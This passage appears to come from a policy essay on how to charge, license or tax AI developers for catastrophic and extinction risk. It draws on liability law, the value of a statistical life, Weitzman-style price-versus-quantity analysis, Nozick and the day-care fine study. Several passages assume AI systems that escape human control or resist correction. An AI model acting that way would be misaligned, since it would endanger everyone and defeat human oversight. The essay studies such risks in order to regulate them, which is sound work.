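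The published descriptions of these proposals mention lawsuits, testing, examiners and penalties, but neither compulsory insurance nor a compensation fund. An opinion article, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, calls for financial backstops, licensing and safety evaluations before AI companies sell shares to the public. It points out that limited liability, under which shareholders can lose no more than they invested, is itself a privilege from the state. Every developer organized as a company therefore already has a kind of cap, but no fund for victims.

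Insurance could not replace the liability bills. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected when a California draft suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they impose. An insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, so a firm that victims cannot sue has little to insure. But liability alone would give the $50 billion firm too little reason to take the precaution, however easy Congress made it to sue. If legislators joined the two in one bill, they would have to state how much cover a developer must carry, and would then have to say who pays for losses above that amount.

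## When a catastrophe leaves no one to pay or be paid

Compulsory insurance, industry pledges and state backstops work only if some people survive to claim the money and someone is left to pay it. If a pathogen or an AI system that escaped human control killed everyone, nobody would be left to do either. Researchers call such an event an existential catastrophe, a term that also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. No company could compensate anyone for human extinction, so charging companies for risking it must serve some other purpose.

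### Deterrence without compensation

A fund compensates victims, and the payments into it can also give companies a reason to be careful. After human extinction nobody would be left to claim, so even a $500 billion fund would compensate no one. The payments can still make companies careful, because they are due while the companies are in business.

One usual reason for governments to collect money from industry before a large disaster is that they expect to help the victims, and advance payments reduce the cost to taxpayers. Trout notes that this reason does not apply to existential risks, because governments are judgment-proof against them too. His other main reason, that a fee can reduce moral hazard, still applies.

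A pledge to pay after a catastrophe deters no one if the catastrophe would kill everyone. In the earlier example of six developers, each rival of the careless firm stood to lose $50 billion if that firm caused a catastrophe, so each had a reason to police it. If everyone died, no rival would receive a bill. The staff of every developer would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful even without a law. But most people care far more about their own lives and their families' lives than about those of eight billion others, and some will believe that a competitor would take the same risk anyway.

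Compulsory insurance fails as well, even though the firm pays its premium in advance. An insurer bases the premium on what it expects to pay out, and it would never pay out for an extinction. However large the policy, the premium would reflect only accidents that leave survivors. Buyers of a catastrophe bond would likewise have no reason to demand a higher coupon for a risk that would make all their other wealth worthless. The charge therefore has to be based on the harm to the public, which in practice means a government has to set it. Weil's punitive damages could also work, since a court would impose them after a smaller accident.

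The risk charge is *p* × (*h* − *a*), where *a* is what the firm could pay afterwards. In an extinction *a* is zero, so the firm owes the full *p* × *h*, and the regulator has to decide what *h* is.

### Putting a figure on everyone

Governments already put a money value on small changes in the risk of death, for example when they decide whether a road needs a crash barrier. If 10,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $1 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call that $1 million the value of a statistical life. US government agencies use values above $10 million, and figures for poor countries are much lower.

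Valuing 8 billion lives at $1 million to $10 million each gives a total of $8,000 trillion to $80,000 trillion. A developer with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing extinction would then owe $800 billion to $8 trillion a year. No company that mainly sells AI models has annual revenue close to $800 billion. Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, according to an opinion article published by Common Dreams in October 2026. Even the lower charge would exceed that amount in a single year, so charging it would amount to a ban.

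| Yearly chance of extinction | Charge at $1 million a life | Charge at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $800 billion | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | $8 billion | $80 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | $80 million | $800 million |

A large developer might pay $8 billion for a risk of 1 in a million, and it would hardly notice $80 million for a risk of 1 in 100 million. So the charge would shut down any developer that cannot persuade the regulator that its risk is around 1 in a million or lower. A licensing authority could demand the same proof without a charge. Either body would struggle to judge that proof, since no evidence about today's models could distinguish a chance of 1 in a million from 1 in 100 million.

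There are good reasons to distrust the total. The value of a statistical life comes from people who face small risks and expect the world to continue if they die. Multiplying it by everyone alive gives 70 to 700 times what the world produces in a year, which nobody could pay or spend. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. And a person living on $2,000 a year would not spend $1,000 of it to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk, so the higher figure does not describe what most people would pay.

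The yearly charge is easier to defend than the total. It is $800 billion, less than 1 per cent of world output, or $100 for each of 8 billion people, which is a believable price for avoiding a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. A charge several times smaller would still force the developer to close, so the regulator doesn't need a precise figure to reach that conclusion.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would tolerate from transformative AI, which could greatly speed up economic growth, without multiplying lives by dollars. If the risk comes all at once, when AI takes over, the planner accepts it only below 0.28 per cent. Six developers that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction every year would together exceed that limit in less than five years, if spreading the risk over time made no difference.

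Other assumptions give other limits. In one scenario, the AI poses an immediate risk of 0.003 per cent and may cause extinction 50 years later if it does not accept correction. The planner then tolerates a probability of up to 1.2 per cent that the AI is uncorrectable. If the risk continues and grows with consumption, the planner never accepts it. These limits are strict compared with the risks that people in the industry describe. The Common Dreams article quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25 per cent. If only one in fifty of those bad outcomes were extinction, the risk would be 0.5 per cent, which is above the planner's limit for an immediate risk.

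A regulator could also set a charge without putting a dollar value on extinction. If a precaution costs $100 million a year and halves the danger, any annual charge above $200 million that falls in proportion to the danger is enough to make the firm take the precaution. But a charge of about that size would not make the firm take a precaution costing $1 billion, and it would let a firm that ought to close stay in business. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) proposes taking a share of revenue, *T* = *R* × *M*, where *M* runs from 0 for a system whose effects match what humanity wants to 1 for one completely at odds with it. Like an insurance premium based on sales, this tax would collect nothing for a model that escaped during testing, before it earned any revenue.

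### What the money could buy

A charge gives a developer the same reason to be careful however the government spends the money, so the proceeds are free for other uses. The main restriction is that developers must not get their own payments back. If the government returned half of each developer's charge, the developer would have half as much reason to reduce it.

Faivre and Cen count funding regulators among the legitimate purposes of an AI tax, along with correcting harm and redistributing gains. Inspectors who can judge a frontier model are expensive, but a modest tax could pay for many of them. It could also fund protection that helps whatever the source of the danger, such as vaccine factories or systems that detect new pathogens early.

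Trout recommends spending the money on safety research. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites estimates that about $50 million went to reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 and that only about 400 people were working on AI alignment in 2022. Both numbers are probably higher now, but six developers paying $450 million each, as in the earlier example, would raise $2.7 billion a year, or 54 times the 2020 sum.

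The government would still have to choose the projects. Trout would instead let developers choose by contributing their own money, and would match their contributions through quadratic financing, the square-root formula described earlier. The formula gives more matching money to a project with many contributors than to one with a single large donor, because each developer would rather let the others pay for research that many of them want.

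Suppose each of three developers would gain 40 cents, through lower fees, from every dollar spent on a project. None would fund it alone, because each dollar would bring back only 40 cents. Under the formula, when all three give equal amounts, one more dollar from any of them adds $3 to the project, so the donor gets back $1.20. If every developer gives until another dollar would bring back no more than a dollar, the project reaches the size at which one more dollar of research is worth exactly a dollar to the three combined.

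Trout expects the projects to need little vetting, because developers would back the ones most likely to lower their fees. That depends on the fees reflecting the danger. If a government set them far below the value of preventing extinction, to keep developers in business, the research would be underfunded by a similar proportion. Developers might also prefer research that reassures the experts who estimate the risk over research that reduces it. And a developer could disguise one gift as several, turning a $3 million project into a $9 million one by sending the money through three subsidiaries.

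### A price or a prohibition

Under a charge, a developer may take the risk if it can afford to pay. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asks when that is acceptable. He considers a rule that lets people violate someone's rights if they fully compensate the victim. He observes that if some injuries cannot be compensated, the rule in effect forbids them, because nobody can meet its condition. Extinction is the clearest example of such an injury, since it would leave no one to compensate.

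Companies that build AI impose a risk of that injury, though, and Nozick finds risk harder to deal with. A society can forbid a risky act, allow it if the person responsible compensates those actually harmed, or allow it if that person compensates everyone exposed to the risk. Compensating only those harmed is usually the cheapest to run, and Nozick describes how it could work even for deaths. People could sell, while alive, the right to the compensation for their deaths, and a company that bought many such rights would collect on the few that came due. After an extinction no company would be left to collect, so the rights would be worthless. That leaves paying everyone in advance, which Nozick suggests may be the next best course when death itself cannot be compensated.

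On the lower valuation, that means sending $100 a year to every person on Earth. Some would gladly accept it, but others would refuse $100 or any other sum, and a developer cannot exempt them from the danger. Nozick distinguishes an amount that makes up for a loss from the price the victim would have agreed to beforehand. That price is usually higher and can be found only through real negotiation, which is impossible with 8 billion people. Fear is another objection to the payment. In one of Nozick's examples, a man learns that somebody may break his arm next month and will then pay him $2,000. He spends the month jumping at noises, although he might have thought $2,000 a fair price for a broken arm.

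These arguments favour prohibition, but Nozick admits he cannot say how small a risk must be before people may impose it without consent. Almost every activity has some tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in disaster, so a ban on all extinction risk would forbid too much. A regulator that prohibits therefore has to choose a probability, just as one that charges does. It would probably owe the developers nothing for stopping them. Nozick thinks society should compensate someone with epilepsy whom it forbids to drive, because nearly everyone drives and being without a car is a serious disadvantage. He thinks it owes no compensation to a manufacturer that has to give up its most profitable process because the process endangers the neighbours, if the manufacturer has other ways to earn a living.

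Economists compare the same two tools by asking what happens when the regulator is wrong about the cost of safety. Pizer explains in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* that a price fixes what a firm pays for a little more safety but leaves the result uncertain, while a limit fixes the result but leaves the cost uncertain. Suppose the $100 million precaution really costs $300 million. Taking it would cut the $50 billion firm's charge by only $250 million, so the firm pays the charge instead. That is the right choice if a $500 billion catastrophe is the only danger, because the precaution costs more than the harm it prevents. But if the precaution also halved a 1 in a million chance of extinction, it would be worth at least another $4 billion a year, and a charge that left out extinction would have led the firm to the wrong choice.

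Martin Weitzman worked out in 1974 which tool does better on average. In his simplest case, the advantage of a price over a limit is

σ² × (*c* − *b*) / 2*c*²

where σ² measures how uncertain the cost is, *c* is how steeply the cost of each further step rises, and *b* is how steeply the benefit of each further step falls. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, apply the comparison to greenhouse gases and find that a price produces several times the net benefit of a limit. They note that a price does better when benefits are flatter and costs steeper.

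For a charge on the probability of catastrophe, *b* is zero, because cutting the chance from 3 in 10,000 to 2 prevents as much expected harm as cutting it from 2 to 1. That favours a price, even when the catastrophe is extinction. But regulators are more likely to act on something they can measure, such as computing power. As computing power increases, the danger may jump once a model becomes capable enough to escape control. Reductions that keep a model just below that threshold would prevent far more expected harm than equal reductions elsewhere, which favours a limit.

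Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, tested that reasoning in a model of the climate and the economy with more than a thousand possible states of the world. He made damage rise suddenly beyond three degrees of warming, so steeply in the extreme version that six degrees destroyed 99.8 per cent of output. The best limit on emissions never beat the best price by more than 10 per cent, partly because a limit controls emissions, whose effect on temperature is uncertain, and partly because either policy, set well, avoided most of the catastrophe. He also assumed the regulator knew where the threshold was. When its position is uncertain, expected damage rises gradually and the case for a limit weakens.

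A cap on computing power has the same weakness, because nobody knows how much computing power makes a model dangerous. But Pizer could assign probabilities to his thousand states. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, instead considers a range of possible probabilities and judges each policy by the worst of them. Under those conditions, limits can be strictly more efficient than taxes. Estimates of AI's danger differ by factors of a hundred or more, so AI is closer to Hill's problem than to Pizer's, and on balance the economic argument also favours a limit.

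*On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* objects that Weitzman's case for limits assumes a fixed tax rate. If harm rises steeply, the state can make the tax rise steeply too. For example, it might charge a developer a modest fee for a training run below some size and $800 billion for one above it. Nobody would pay the second fee, so it would in effect ban larger runs. The state would also have to collect the fee before the run began, as it does with a licence, because a judgment-proof developer could otherwise start training and never pay.

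### When a fee becomes permission

Charging companies for the risks they create may make them feel entitled to create those risks. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of parents who collected their children late from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The researchers counted late arrivals at ten private centres for 20 weeks in 1998. At the start of the fifth week, six of the centres, chosen at random, began to fine parents 10 shekels, about $2.70, for arriving more than ten minutes late. The other four never introduced a fine. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

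| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Four centres without it | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. Parents may have been careful at first because they did not know what the centre would do if they came late too often. It might have expelled the child, for instance. When the centre introduced only a small fine, they may have concluded that nothing worse would happen. Alternatively, parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Either explanation can account for why parents kept coming late after the fine ended.

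The effect may not be general. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the same situation to people in online surveys. Respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and the researchers found no sign that the fine changed how people judged lateness morally. Answers about an imagined day-care centre are weaker evidence than the behaviour of real parents, but one experiment in ten centres is also limited support for a general rule.

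Gneezy and Rustichini grant that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. The fine that increased it was 10 shekels, less than 1 per cent of a month's fees, and a charge on AI developers would be most likely to backfire in the same way if it were low. An engineer who objects to a risky launch might be told that the company has already paid for the risk. If the first explanation is right, the state can prevent this by keeping the power to suspend a developer and using it often enough for companies to take it seriously. If the second is right, that power may not restore the restraint companies showed before the charge, and the charge itself has to be high enough to deter risky launches. Officials who depend on the revenue may also hesitate to close the companies that provide it.

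### Licences and charges together

The Common Dreams article argues that liability insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds all assume that money can repair the harm afterwards. It concludes that only regulation beforehand works for catastrophic or existential harm, meaning licences, independent tests before release and the legal power to halt an activity. For extinction, the article is right about every arrangement that pays out after the event, but it overlooks charges that deter without compensating anyone.

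However, the article's figures suggest that a charge of the usual size would be too weak to encourage a pause. It reports that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's $518 billion of computing contracts are non-cancellable. Spread evenly over ten years, the company would owe about $41 billion a year even if it stopped training. Avoiding a $450 million charge by pausing would offset about 1 per cent of that. The article proposes a licence under which the government could order a pause regardless of the contracts.

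But a licence gives a company no reason to be safer than its terms require. If a regulator accepted any developer whose yearly chance of causing extinction was below 1 in a million, a developer just under that limit would gain nothing by becoming ten times safer. A charge on the remaining risk would reward the improvement. Even so, Trout does not intend his fee to replace regulation fully. He expects it to produce estimates of the risk, which officials could then use to write better rules. The article itself would make insurance and compensation funds scaled to plausible harms a condition of the licence. These would still help the survivors of a lesser catastrophe.

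It would also make executives personally liable, beyond what the company or its insurers could cover, if they certified a model as safe without due care or overrode safety findings. This could deter executives from risking even extinction if prosecutors acted on the false certificate itself. If prosecutors had to wait for the catastrophe, the threat would fail for the same reason as a pledge to pay afterwards, because no one would be left to enforce it.

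*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* warns that licensing can lead to regulatory capture, in which the largest companies bend the rules to their advantage, because a start-up would face the same requirements as a corporation with a large legal department. A charge scaled to danger would be easier on a small developer with a harmless model. Trout would give his programme an expiry date, or shift more of the responsibility to companies over time, so that it did not continue after it stopped being useful. But the American oil spill tax has lapsed four times, and a charge meant to prevent extinction should not depend on a legislature renewing it.

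### Developers beyond the levy's reach

A developer can escape a charge by working in a country that does not collect it. For most harms, a company that leaves at least takes some of the danger with it. But human extinction would include the people of the country it left, wherever the model was trained. If a developer moved abroad and carried on as before, the risk would be unchanged and the government would have lost its power to inspect the company.

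A country's gain from acting alone depends on whether the danger comes from the race between developers or from each developer separately. In the earlier example of three developers in a race, the yearly chance of catastrophe fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per cent if one of them stopped, so driving one out of business would help even if the other two were foreign. If any one developer could create the whole risk, driving out all but one would achieve nothing. The charge could even do harm if it closed a careful company whose staff and customers then joined a careless one.

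The Common Dreams article argues that this is an ordinary collective-action problem, which governments can solve with enforceable agreements, as Cold War rivals did when they accepted international inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, and training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, so inspectors would know where to look. The article criticizes Washington for not offering Beijing an agreement that either side could verify.

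Governments could also collect a levy at the same few factories. If the countries that host them taxed each advanced chip, as the United States taxed each barrel of oil at the refinery or the port, developers everywhere would pay through higher chip prices. Like the oil tax, this would charge careful and careless buyers alike, and it would miss models trained on chips that companies already own. A government's own laboratory would be even harder to charge, because a state that taxed it would only be moving money between its own accounts.
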